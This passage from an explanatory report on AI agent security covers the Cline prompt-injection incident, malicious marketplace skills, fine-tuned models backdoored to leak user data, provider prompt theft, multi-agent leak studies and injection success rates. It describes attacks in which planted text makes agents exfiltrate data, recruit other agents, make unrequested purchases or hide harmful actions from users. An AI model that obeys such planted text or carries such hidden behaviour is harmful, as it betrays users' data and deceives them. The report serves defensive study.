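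Snyk's announcement is less reliable than the technical account. Its headline puts prompt injection at 36%, but its table gives 2.6%. It also reports passwords or keys in 10.9% of ClawHub skills, whereas Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found them in 34 skills, which is under 1%. According to the announcement, a skill installed in the past month has a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw. That would be true only if people chose skills at random, and none of the 100 popular skills on skills.sh had a critical flaw. However, the researchers saw malicious skills with many downloads, and they note that publishers can inflate the count.

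The announcement also says the critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of confirmed malicious skills. But the researchers found those skills by checking what the scanner had flagged. Any malicious skills the scanner missed aren't in the sample, so the figure doesn't show how many there are.

The confirmed cases included skills that stole credentials, sent user data to an attacker or installed a backdoor. One publisher had produced more than 40 skills that followed the same pattern. Eight of the 76 were still available when Snyk published its findings. Snyk does not claim that every malicious skill led to a successful theft, and neither account gives a number of victims.

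Reviewing a skill at publication would not catch every danger. A skill for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, ran every few hours without supervision and downloaded its instructions again each time. Whoever controlled the server could therefore change the behaviour of every agent using the skill. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this as a bad design but report no misuse of it. MCP tool descriptions have the same weakness, since a server can replace one after the user has approved it. The researchers recommend that skill authors publish complete packages and leave updates to the marketplace, which could then check each version.

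Careless skills may be a bigger source of leaks than malicious ones. Snyk's *280+ Leaky Skills* (2026) reports 283 skills that expose credentials or use them insecurely. Some tell users to paste an access key into the conversation or have the agent print it. If another company hosts the model, that company receives the key too.

### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source programming agent. In December 2025 its developers set up a second agent, running on Claude, to sort issues filed in Cline's public GitHub repository. Any GitHub user could file an issue, and the sorting agent could run commands. Its job shared a store of reusable build files with the job that published new versions of Cline overnight. Only the overnight job of the two held the publishing credentials, but someone who took control of the sorting agent could reach those credentials by tampering with the shared files.

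The security researcher Adnan Khan reported this privately on 1 January 2026. After several attempts to get a response, he published his findings on 9 February under the name Clinejection. Cline removed the sorting agent within about an hour and began replacing its credentials. But it left a working token for npm, the public registry that developers install JavaScript packages from.

On 17 February someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The only change from the previous version was an added instruction that also installed OpenClaw on the user's computer. The release was available for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. Cline's extensions for code editors were unaffected. The company released a clean version, revoked the token and switched to short-lived credentials issued for each release, so that there would be no lasting token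 to steal. Khan said he had not attacked Cline and that someone else had found and used his test.

OpenClaw is a legitimate program, and there are no reports that this release stole anyone's data. The download count also overstates the number of people affected, since automated systems download packages too. But whoever published the release could have included an instruction to copy passwords instead, and it would have run on the same machines.

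Cline's users could not have prevented this by being careful with their own agents, because the planted text would have gone to an agent they did not run and may not have known about. The developers could have prevented it by applying least privilege to that agent, since sorting issues requires reading and labeling them, not running commands. They also had more than five weeks to fix the problem between the private report and its publication.

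### Models trained to leak

A company that avoids unknown skills might still download an unknown model. People publish fine-tuned versions of open models for medicine, law and many other fields, and a user can't tell from the billions of numbers in a model whether it was trained to do harm. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, April 2026) tests what a dishonest fine-tuner could do with a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only under conditions its maker has chosen.

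The attacker in their threat model publishes a specialised model on a site such as Hugging Face. A user downloads it and gives it two common tools, one that looks up what the agent remembers about the user and one that searches the web. The attacker also runs a server that poses as an ordinary search or documentation service. When the user's question contains certain everyday words from the model's field, the model answers it but also looks up the user's details and sends them to that server in what appears to be a search.

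This attack needs only two parts of the lethal trifecta, private data and a way to send it out. The malicious instruction is already in the model, so nobody has to plant one in an email, and a filter that checks incoming text would have nothing to find when the data first leaves.

Zhang and Pei built backdoors into three open models with between 7 and 20 billion parameters, with versions aimed at livestreamers, people caring for someone with Alzheimer's disease, and students of AI. When asked 1,000 questions containing the trigger words, each version looked up the user's details and then made a request to the attacker's server 94.3% to 98.8% of the time. On 5,000 ordinary questions, this happened at most 1.2% of the time, and at most 0.3% when the trigger required two or more words. Scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1%, so a buyer comparing models by quality would not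 notice the backdoor.

The researchers did all of this in a sealed test environment with invented user data. The high success rate is less surprising because they trained the models to do this. The study's main contribution is showing that the training worked on several models without visibly damaging them.

If the conversation continues, the attacker's server can return a relevant-looking answer that leads the model to draw out more details. Between 81% and 87% of such answers got past a search-ranking system and either of two filters for planted instructions. From this, the researchers estimate that a fully cooperative user would leak about 7.8 items of a ten-item profile, such as name and location, in five turns. The estimate falls to about 2.6 items if there is only an even chance at each turn that the user carries on and the trigger remains active.

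These are calculations rather than observations of conversations, and Zhang and Pei describe the first as an upper bound. The numbers also don't match their printed formula. With two new items per successful turn, it is

expected items = 2 × (p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵)

where p is the chance that a turn succeeds. For a cooperative user, p is the 97% activation rate multiplied by the 81% to 87% delivery rate, or about 0.79 to 0.84. The formula then gives between five and six items, not 7.8. The higher figure is close to what results if a failed turn has no effect on later ones. Either way, longer conversations leak more, but neither number is a forecast.

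The study uses ordinary tools that many people who run open models at home or at work combine. The attacker's harder task is to get the right people to choose the model, which the researchers did not test. They report no such model in circulation. They also did not study agents that can contact only approved addresses, as some centrally hosted services require. The defences they recommend include that restriction and keeping the tool that reads memory separate from the tool that contacts the internet. They did not test either defence, but both can work even if nobody detects the backdoor.

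### Two million decoys

Many agents run on models that their users cannot host themselves. A developer may send requests to a router such as OpenRouter, which forwards each request to one of many inference providers, the companies that run the models. The provider receives the whole prompt, including any emails, files or passwords in the agent's context.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the industrial security company Dragos tested what happens to prompts after they leave the customer. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique decoy web link and unique decoy credentials, such as access keys for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The keys worked but opened empty accounts that logged every attempt to use them. If someone used a key, Dragos could look up which prompt had contained it,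 where that prompt had gone and which privacy settings it had.

Attackers stole data from three hosting providers, starting as early as mid-July, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest theft, of about 200 AWS keys. Dragos had sent each key in a single request to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The thief obtained every request from those periods, tried some of the keys within hours and searched the AWS accounts for more credentials. Secrets from two of the breached providers were found on the same rented server, so the same attacker had probably broken into both.

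Some prompts leaked without a break-in because sellers on one marketplace for AI computing offered models at the lowest price, switched on logging and kept what customers sent. One person on a home internet connection in France took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand. One of the decoy keys this person tested had gone through a router that passed some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped doing this.

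Dragos also traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems it could not identify. One seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. The Hacker News does not report what they contained, but the case shows a host can change a customer's prompts as well as copy them. An agent's user would see no sign of this in their own logs.

Systems belonging to a Chinese AI lab, which Dragos has not named, opened the links in more than half of the decoy prompts sent to the lab's models between July and October. They opened the links in about two thirds of the prompts marked either "no data collection" or Zero Data Retention, a setting that is supposed to mean the provider does not store the prompt after answering. They also opened links from prompts that Dragos had sent to American companies reselling the lab's models, so choosing an American host did not keep those prompts from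 the lab.

### What the decoys prove

Anyone who uses a key that existed in only one prompt must have obtained it from that prompt or a copy. The October thief had every key sent to one provider in certain periods, which is strong evidence that the keys were stolen at the provider or on the way to it. They could in principle have leaked from Dragos, but such a leak would probably have exposed keys meant for many providers.

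The decoys are weaker evidence of where the copying happened. The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model ran, so Dragos concludes that the thief was copying traffic where it first arrived. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) notes that this is an interpretation, not a confirmed cause. If Dragos is right, the thief would still have had a copy of every prompt even if the provider had deleted them all on schedule, as promised.

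An opened link is weaker evidence than a used key, because software can open links without a person reading anything. On 24 November, MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, responded to OpenRouter's announcement by saying that a security monitoring system had extracted links from some requests, stored them and automatically opened some of them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the requests included ones marked Zero Data Retention. MiniMax said it had since switched the system off on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the stored links. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that the rest of a prompt or reply had gone to outsiders.

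Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, somebody posted the link it contained in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it, which automatic scanning does not explain. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so the person who posted it had another source. Dragos believes this was a stored copy of the full prompt, but a stored list of links would also have been enough, so the case proves only that someone kept the link.

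Dragos says attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, since the providers processed them alongside the decoys. That is likely, but Dragos can't tell from the decoys whose requests were copied or what anyone did with them. Providers where no one tried the decoy keys aren't necessarily safe either, because the test wouldn't detect a thief who copied prompts without trying the keys, or a company that stored prompts against its own policy. The published accounts also don't say how many providers Dragos tested, so a breach rate can't be calculated from the three that were breached.

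### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), published on 22 November, announced that the company had removed three providers and withdrawn Zero Data Retention status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's access point for one model). Some of these endpoints belonged to providers the researchers had flagged, and it withdrew the status from the others as a precaution. The company said the findings showed no breach of its own systems and that it had notified all potentially affected customers.

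OpenRouter is adapting the decoy method for regular use and checking whether providers forward requests to third parties. An endpoint that lost its status must pass checks to regain it. This is better than accepting a provider's written policy, but regular decoys will still miss a patient thief for the same reasons as before. By 1 December OpenRouter had not named the three providers it removed. Dragos has not named its three either, and KBY Technologies notes that neither company has said whether the two groups are the same.

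Problems at different suppliers can combine, as a notice from Together AI shows. The company had collected samples of customer prompts for testing, mostly on four days in June and July, and stored them privately. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an AI coding agent then mistakenly put a credential for that store in the company's public code. An outsider used the credential to download the samples, which exposed prompts from customers who had never used the agent. The samples included five decoy credentials planted by security researchers, and TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* adds that the outsider then tested secrets found in the samples.

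Hosts depend on suppliers of their own. NEAR AI reported in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that an intruder got in through a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran its models. On 8 November the intruder could have watched requests as the server processed them, including those in the company's confidential mode. The intruder also obtained chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older system. NEAR AI has fixed the flaw and replaced the affected credentials. In the same month, Ofonagoro reported a second security incident at the host Fireworks AI in *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (2026). It exposed some conversations between users and the assistant in Notion, a note-taking product.

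Customers can limit how many companies see a prompt by sending it directly to a provider they have chosen, and they can keep passwords out of prompts. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, has told users of three of those models to treat any secrets they sent as exposed and to revoke them.

Running the model on the company's own computers keeps prompts away from hosts. The cheapest complete machine Dragos lists for this costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks the expense makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work. The company must also still trust the model's supplier, because the attack Zhang and Pei studied targets people who download a model and run it themselves.

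## What changes when agents pass work to one another?

Suppose the project manager's company replaces its office agent with a team of agents. One reads incoming mail, one searches the accounts, and one sends messages. The manager deals only with an orchestrator, an agent that divides a task among other agents and combines their results. When the manager asks whether the company has paid the roofing contractor, the orchestrator forwards the question to the accounts agent, gets a reply in plain language and writes an answer. If the manager also wants to let the contractor know, the orchestrator passes the result to the messaging agent.

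Each agent now has its own privileges. The accounts agent can read the ledger but can't send anything, and the messaging agent can email anyone but can't read the ledger. However, the agents can use each other's access, so this separation falls short of least privilege. A stranger's email can shape the mail agent's reply to the orchestrator, which may then request a bank statement from the accounts agent and have the messaging agent send it, all through permitted steps. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, traces such failures to handoffs that lose a request's origin, purpose or scope.

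Agents also tend to trust each other's messages. According to *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), models appear to apply looser rules to requests from other agents than to requests from people. Hardly anyone reads these messages, because the user sees only the final answer and most security filters check only what enters or leaves the whole system.

### OMNI-LEAK: a theft that no single agent could commit

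Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, built an orchestrator with two agents under it, one that answered questions from a staff database and one that sent email. The database had a public table and a private one, which held employees' Social Security numbers. When a user lacked the right privileges, the database agent could not read the private table or even find out that it existed, so that user could not get the numbers by asking for them, however they worded the request.

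The attacker instead planted instructions in a text field of the public table. The researchers did not specify how the text got there, but suggested that a junior employee might have permission to edit the table, or that the company's software might automatically file a customer's complaint in it. Nothing happened until someone with access to the private table asked an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague works in. The database agent then read the planted text, fetched the numbers using that person's privileges and got the orchestrator to have them emailed to the attacker.

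The access control worked as designed, but the system still became a confused deputy. The lethal trifecta was split between two agents. The database agent had private data and an outsider's text, but only the notification agent, which had no database access, could send mail. A designer who checked each agent separately could have approved both, because neither had all three parts of the trifecta.

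Naik and colleagues tried ten attack texts, each in a version that relied on knowing the database's layout and a version that didn't. With five ordinary questions, three sizes of database and ten repeats, that made 3,000 runs per model. They counted a success only if the correct numbers reached the attacker's address, and reported the average number of user queries per theft:

E = total runs ÷ successful runs, rounded up.

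When the attacker did not know the layout, GPT-4.1-mini leaked the numbers once every 7 to 9 queries (11% to 14%), Gemini 2.5 Flash once every 14 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once every 34 to 56. Neither o4-mini nor Claude Sonnet 4 leaked them. Knowing the layout helped the attacker only a little, so hiding it is a weak defence. The size of the database made no consistent difference.

To see whether the number of agents matters, the researchers also tested smaller and larger teams. These are the queries per theft for the medium-sized database, again without knowledge of its layout:

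| Model | Database agent alone | With an orchestrator | With a notification agent too | With two more agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 25 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 250 | 46 | 34 | 28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 41 | 20 | 42 |
| o4-mini | 250 | 500 | No thefts | No thefts |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No thefts | 450 | No thefts | No thefts |

The two GPT-4.1 models became easier to exploit as the team grew, but the other three did not. The set-ups are also hard to compare because the two smaller ones had no mail tool, so the attacker's goal there was to copy the private data into the public table instead of emailing it. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes copied the data but never sent the email, possibly because its training covered suspicious emails. Only the last two columns use identical attacks, and the agents added between them (one for reports, one for calendars) barely affected GPT-4.1-mini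 but halved the theft rate for Gemini.

Which model does which job seems to matter more than the number of agents. With Claude Sonnet 4 as orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini in the agents below it, the attacker succeeded once every 6 to 16 queries. With the roles reversed, the attacker's best rate was once in 84 queries, and most set-ups had no thefts. In the first arrangement, GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the planted instruction before passing it up, so the orchestrator received what looked like an ordinary report from another agent. A company that puts its most robust model in charge and cheaper ones underneath may therefore gain less protection than it expects.

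The researchers warn that an attack that succeeds once in 500 queries could leak data within five days at a company of 100 people, if everyone has access to the private table and asks one question a day that retrieves the planted text. Even then, the chance of at least one theft in 500 queries would be 1 − (1 − 1/500)⁵⁰⁰, or about 63%. The attacks also disrupted ordinary work. On the medium-sized database, GPT-4.1-mini answered every ordinary question correctly without the planted text and about 76% with it, so some users would have noticed the errors.

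### AgentLeak: what an audit of the final answer misses

*OMNI-LEAK* counted data that reached an attacker, whereas *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) examined the messages agents send each other during a task. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent returned an appointment confirmation that leaked nothing, but its message to a second agent contained the patient's complete medical record.

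The benchmark distinguishes seven channels through which data can spread: the final output, messages between agents, requests to tools, results from tools, shared memory, system logs, and saved files. It has 1,000 scenarios, split equally among healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario gives the agents 29 sensitive details, but the task requires only three. Passing on any of the others counts as a leak.

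The researchers ran each scenario on five models, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker, which produced 4,979 usable pairs. Of the three channels measured at this scale, messages between the two agents leaked in 68.8% of two-agent runs, shared memory in 46.7%, and the final output in 27.2%. The final output leaked in 43.2% of single-agent runs, so an auditor who read only final answers would miss the leaks in the other two channels and conclude that the second agent had made the system safer.

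| Model | Leak in final output | Leak in messages between agents | Clean output, leak inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |

Final answers can even give the wrong ranking. GPT-4o comes second of the five on final output and fourth on internal messages.

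In 2,076 of *AgentLeak*'s runs (41.7%), the final answer was clean but the messages or memory leaked data. Since 68.9% of runs leaked somewhere, an output audit would have missed about 60% of the leaking runs (41.7 ÷ 68.9). *AgentLeak* describes output audits as missing 41.7% of violations, but that figure is the share of all runs. The problem was most common in healthcare, affecting 62.4% of healthcare runs.

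A leak here means over-sharing between agents of the same system. El Yagoubi and colleagues distinguish this from a breach, since no outsider has the data yet. Attackers didn't cause most of the leaks either. Half the scenarios had no attacker, and internal messages leaked in 69.3% of those, compared with 66.3% under the strongest attacks. They say elsewhere that attacks roughly double the rate, which these figures contradict. The benchmark's attack success rate of 79.9% is also hard to interpret, because it counts any leak in an attacked run, including leaks that would have happened anyway.

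Over-sharing between agents can still help a thief. In the roofing company's team, an accounts agent that attaches the whole ledger to every reply puts it in the context of agents that read mail from strangers. Over-sharing also sends data outside the system when agents use outside tools, because whoever runs those tools can read the requests. In a smaller test of 100 scenarios per model, agents included unnecessary sensitive details in their tool requests 62% to 86% of the time.

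The usual filters don't prevent these internal leaks, because they check only what leaves the system. In a test without attackers, one output filter cut leaks in final answers from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. None of the four popular agent frameworks the researchers examined had a built-in way to filter messages between agents. A prototype that masked unneeded details inside the system reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. A hospital would probably accept that loss, but completion fell much further, to between 35% and 65%, when the researchers barred agents from sharing any sensitive data.

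These results come from teams of two agents and from models released in 2024. A language model also did most of the leak detection, although a human expert agreed with its judgment on 94 of the 100 leaks checked.

### ServiceNow's agents recruit each other

In November 2025 the security firm AppOmni disclosed that text from outsiders could make one agent misuse another in Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI product. Many companies use ServiceNow's software to run their help desks. Now Assist agents can find and call on each other for tasks they can't finish alone, even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. Three default settings make this possible: the standard models support it, the software groups agents published to the same channel into one team, and each new agent is marked as discoverable. AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello found that many administrators don't realise their agents are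 connected.

In his test, the attacker was a user who could file help-desk tickets but could not read other people's. The attacker filed a ticket containing planted instructions, and an administrator then had an agent categorise it, a harmless task. That agent recruited a second one, which could read and change records, and the second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's own ticket, which the attacker could read. In other tests, agents emailed records out or gave the attacker's account administrator rights. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

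As in OMNI-LEAK, the data leaked through a more privileged user's session, because Now Assist agents normally run with the privileges of whoever starts the interaction.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and revised its documentation to explain the risk more clearly. ServiceNow chose to connect the agents by default, although customers can change every setting involved. The revised documentation helps only the administrators who read it. AppOmni recommends that a person approve each use of powerful tools, such as those that edit records or send mail. It also recommends that companies put agents in separate teams by task, so that a tricked agent could recruit only the few others on its team. Its other recommendation is constant monitoring, which it sells. The Hacker News quotes Costello as saying that companies that haven't looked closely at these settings are "likely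 already at risk", but that does not mean they have lost data. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents hosted at MIT, lists the finding as risk research, not as an incident.

### When the other agent belongs to someone else

All the agents in a ServiceNow team work for the same company. Agents can also delegate work to agents outside the company through standards such as Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different vendors and organisations find each other and exchange tasks. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested what a malicious outside agent could do through such a connection.

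Unit 42 demonstrated an attack it calls agent session smuggling. It built a financial assistant that handled a user's portfolio and delegated requests for market news to a research assistant run by the attacker. Before delivering the news, the research assistant asked the financial assistant harmless-looking questions, and the answers revealed the user's chat history, the financial assistant's standing instructions and a description of its tools. In a second demonstration, the financial assistant bought ten shares that the user had not asked for.

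A malicious agent can hold a conversation, remember earlier answers and base its next question on them, whereas a malicious MCP server, like the one in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, usually returns fixed text. The user would probably see none of the conversation, because an ordinary chat window shows only the final reply. The exchange was visible in the developers' version of the interface.

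Unit 42 did not find a flaw in A2A itself and had not seen the technique used in a real attack. It built both agents itself and gives no success rates. It recommends that agents present signed credentials before they work together, which would prevent impersonation but wouldn't stop a correctly identified agent from being dishonest. It also recommends confirming sensitive actions through a separate channel that the model can't influence. That would address the share purchase more directly, but it would do less about the leaked chat history, because the software wouldn't treat answering a partner's question as a sensitive action.

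Unit 42 considers the risk lower where one administrator controls every agent, but attacks are still possible. Its paper *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* describes tests on a sample application built with Amazon Bedrock, a service for running teams of agents. With only an ordinary user's access to the chatbot, the researchers got individual agents to describe their instructions and tools, and got one to file a fraudulent refund request. They found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself. They had left off its built-in filter for prompt attacks, which stopped every attack they tried when it was turned on. The researchers typed these attacks directly into the chat, which made them easier to filter than text that another agent has paraphrased.

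### Do more agents always mean more risk?

The table from OMNI-LEAK contains exceptions, and so does the broadest comparison so far, *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which has more. It tested a single agent and teams arranged in various ways on the same harmful tasks, 13 designs in all. Most teams completed more tasks than the single agent did, but some completed fewer.

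In browser tasks with GPT-4o, a single agent completed 10% of the harmful requests. An orchestrator with one helper completed 5%, and an orchestrator with two specialists completed 38%. The researchers think that splitting the work hid its purpose, since a specialist told only to fill in a form can't tell what the form is for. A team in which every agent could see the whole task and talk to every other completed 7%. In programming tasks, the worst design was instead a chain of agents that each worked on the previous one's output, which completed 42.5%, against 9.4% for a single agent. GPT-5.4, a newer model, completed at most 3% in the browser tasks and none in the programming tasks under any design.

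This study measured misuse by the system's own user, not planted instructions or data theft, so its percentages don't apply to those attacks. Its explanation may still apply, because an agent told only to email a file to an address cannot know that the user never asked for the file to be sent.

Showing every agent the whole task increases the risk of leaking private data. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Topology Matters*, gave one agent in a network invented personal details and had another try to extract them over ten rounds. More details leaked when the network had more connections and when the two agents were closer together. Liu and colleagues recommend sparse or hierarchical networks, in which few agents talk directly. They advise against fully connected networks like the team that did best in Hagag's browser tests.

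Messages between agents aren't necessarily the weakest point either. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports that planted instructions succeeded 43% of the time when they arrived in a tool's output, which a single agent also reads, and 31% of the time when they arrived in a message from another agent. Yang and colleagues point out that many attacks shown on teams would work on one agent, and that this can be tested by removing the link between the agents and running the attack again.

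Keeping all the work in one agent also has a drawback. In the single agents examined in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), all the tools shared one context with no deliberate separation, so a stranger's email and a salary table can end up side by side. Splitting the work between agents can keep them apart, provided that very little passes between those agents.

*L3M* (2026) describes a strict version for an agent that sorts bug reports, the job in which Cline's agent was exposed to strangers' text. The sorting agent never reads the reports. A separate program gives each one to a new subagent that has no access to project files or the network. The program asks the subagent one question, such as whether the report concerns a particular kind of fault, and accepts only one of three preset words as an answer. Each report can therefore pass at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6,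 bits of information to the sorting agent. A stranger could still cause a wrong answer but could not send an instruction or an address. The protection is lost if the sorting agent also opens the report.

Three words are too few for most work. *AgentSys* (2026) lets its isolated workers return structured data, such as a date or a price, and the main agent rejects anything that isn't in the right format. This is more useful but less strict, since a correctly formatted field can still contain a sentence an outsider wrote. By contrast, OMNI-LEAK's database agent read the outsider's text and the private table in the same context, and replied in free text to an orchestrator that was able to have email sent.

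A subagent can also inherit confidential data when it is created, because some systems start it with a copy of the main agent's conversation. *APPA* (2026) therefore gives the copy every restriction that applied to the original. Without that rule, an agent barred from sending data out after reading a salary table could create a copy of itself that had the table in its context and was free to send it.

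## How often do attacks succeed against current models?

Attack success rates in the experiments described so far range from zero to 100%. Some of that variation comes from differences between models, and much of the rest from how researchers designed the tests. The success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal, so it depends on which goal the researchers chose and what they counted as an attempt.

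### How a test works

Researchers start a test by giving the office agent a legitimate task, such as summarising the roofing contractor's latest emails. They plant an instruction in something the agent will read, perhaps one of those emails, telling it to forward the building budget to an outside address. They also define what counts as a successful attack. A simple program can check whether the budget reached the address, but less clear-cut goals need a judge, usually another language model. A good test also measures whether the agent finishes the legitimate task, because an agent that refused to open any email would leak nothing but be useless.

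Attacks can be fixed or adaptive. In a fixed test, every model faces the same prepared attack texts. Such tests are easy to run and repeat, but developers can train their models to resist well-known texts. An adaptive attacker sees what the agent did and revises the attack.

*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 46 tasks in which a malicious user asked the agent directly for something harmful. On average, unsafe outcomes rose from about 35% with fixed requests to 42% when another model kept rewriting the requests. GPT-5.4's rate rose from 21.7% to 39.1%. The two Claude models had fewer unsafe outcomes with the rewritten requests, possibly because the rewriting made the requests look more suspicious, but for Claude Opus 4.6 the difference was only four tasks.

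The wording of a fixed attack also affects how often it succeeds. Li and colleagues also planted instructions in emails, web pages and other outside content, using three standard templates for the same set of tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the unsafe outcome rate was 7.2% for the first template, 10.5% for the second and 39.2% for the third. A benchmark that used only the first template would have made this model look fairly safe.

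### Gray Swan's public competition

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, ran a public competition with adaptive human attackers and $40,000 in prizes, and published the results in March 2026. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded.

The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In each, the participant controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a comment in a code repository. An attack succeeded only if the agent took a specific harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid it from the user in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply. The harmful actions included marking an important email as read and adding a backdoor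 to a program, so the results are not rates of data theft.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Agents that call tools were the most vulnerable, at 4.82%, compared with 3.13% for computer use and 2.51% for coding. Computer use raised Gemini's overall rate considerably, because 16.2% of attempts succeeded there.

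These rates count only attacks that stayed hidden, but a thief may not care about being noticed once the data has left. Counting attacks whether or not they were hidden, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its official rate. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 did so in between 1% and 3% of attempts.

The success rate also depends on the denominator. Participants could try an attack, look at the agent's response and submit the attempt for judging only if it seemed promising. Dziemian and colleagues divided successes by all attempts, which gives 3.2% overall. Dividing by the 67,634 submissions instead would give 12.8%.

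In other ways the competition made attacks easier. Attackers could see the conversation up to the point of the attack and which tools the agent had used, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. A stranger who emails a company usually knows none of this. The researchers therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. The competition did not test attackers who adapt over several turns of the same conversation.

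Anthropic and OpenAI helped design the scenarios and their models did best, which might raise suspicion, but Amazon and Meta also helped and their models were generally more vulnerable. Participants saw the models under random names, so they could not single out a particular company.

#### Does a more capable model resist better?

Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates for the 13 models with their scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was weak (r = −0.31) and not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2. They conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its capability, but 13 models are too few to rule out a moderate effect of capability.

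Within a model family, more capable models tended to resist attacks better. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5. *AgentCanary* found the same pattern in three sizes of Qwen 3.5, where unsafe outcomes fell from 54.5% in the smallest to 43.5% in the largest. A company choosing between suppliers can't infer security from a model's general test scores, but switching from a small model to a large one from the same supplier will probably help.

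### What happens when attackers keep trying

A low success rate offers limited protection if an attacker can try many times. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term in brackets is the chance that one try fails, and raising it to the power n gives the chance that all of them fail. Using the lowest and highest rates from the competition:

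| Success rate per try | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | Tries for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 139 |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 8.5% | 59% | More than 99.9% | 8 |

The attacker needs about 17 times as many tries against the stronger model, so resistance still matters. But sending email costs almost nothing, and an agent at a large company may read thousands of outside messages a day.

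Real attempts are not independent, though, partly because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, an average of more than 300 per scenario, and in 24 of the 37 scenarios none succeeded. Suppose nine out of ten tasks resist every attack, and attacks on the tenth succeed 5% of the time. The average success rate is 0.5%, as in the first row of the table, but an attacker who picks one task at random and tries 100 times has only about a 10% chance of success, because nine of the ten tasks never yield.

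Figures for Claude Opus 4.6 show the same effect. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card (the document a developer publishes about a model's tests), reports that a single attack on a computer-using agent succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. The formula gives an 86% chance of at least one success after ten tries and practically 100% after 200. Anthropic measured 78.6% after 200 tries, or 57.1% with safeguards on. An agent that can eventually be compromised more than half the time is hardly safe, although attacks on some tasks evidently almost always failed.

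Attackers also learn which attacks work, so their later tries are more likely to succeed. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker who needed hundreds of tries to find a text that works therefore needs only a few more to use it on the next victim.

Attacks that work on one model can also work on others. Those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Sixty-three versions of one participant's template, with small changes of wording, succeeded across 21 scenarios and nine models. A thief could therefore develop an attack privately against one model and send it to companies that use another, without those companies seeing the failed attempts.

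Defenders can make attacks less likely to succeed than the formula predicts by blocking a sender after the first suspicious message. The formula helps show why a 0.5% success rate is not negligible, but it can't predict when a particular company will lose data.

### AgentCanary: planted text is the easier part

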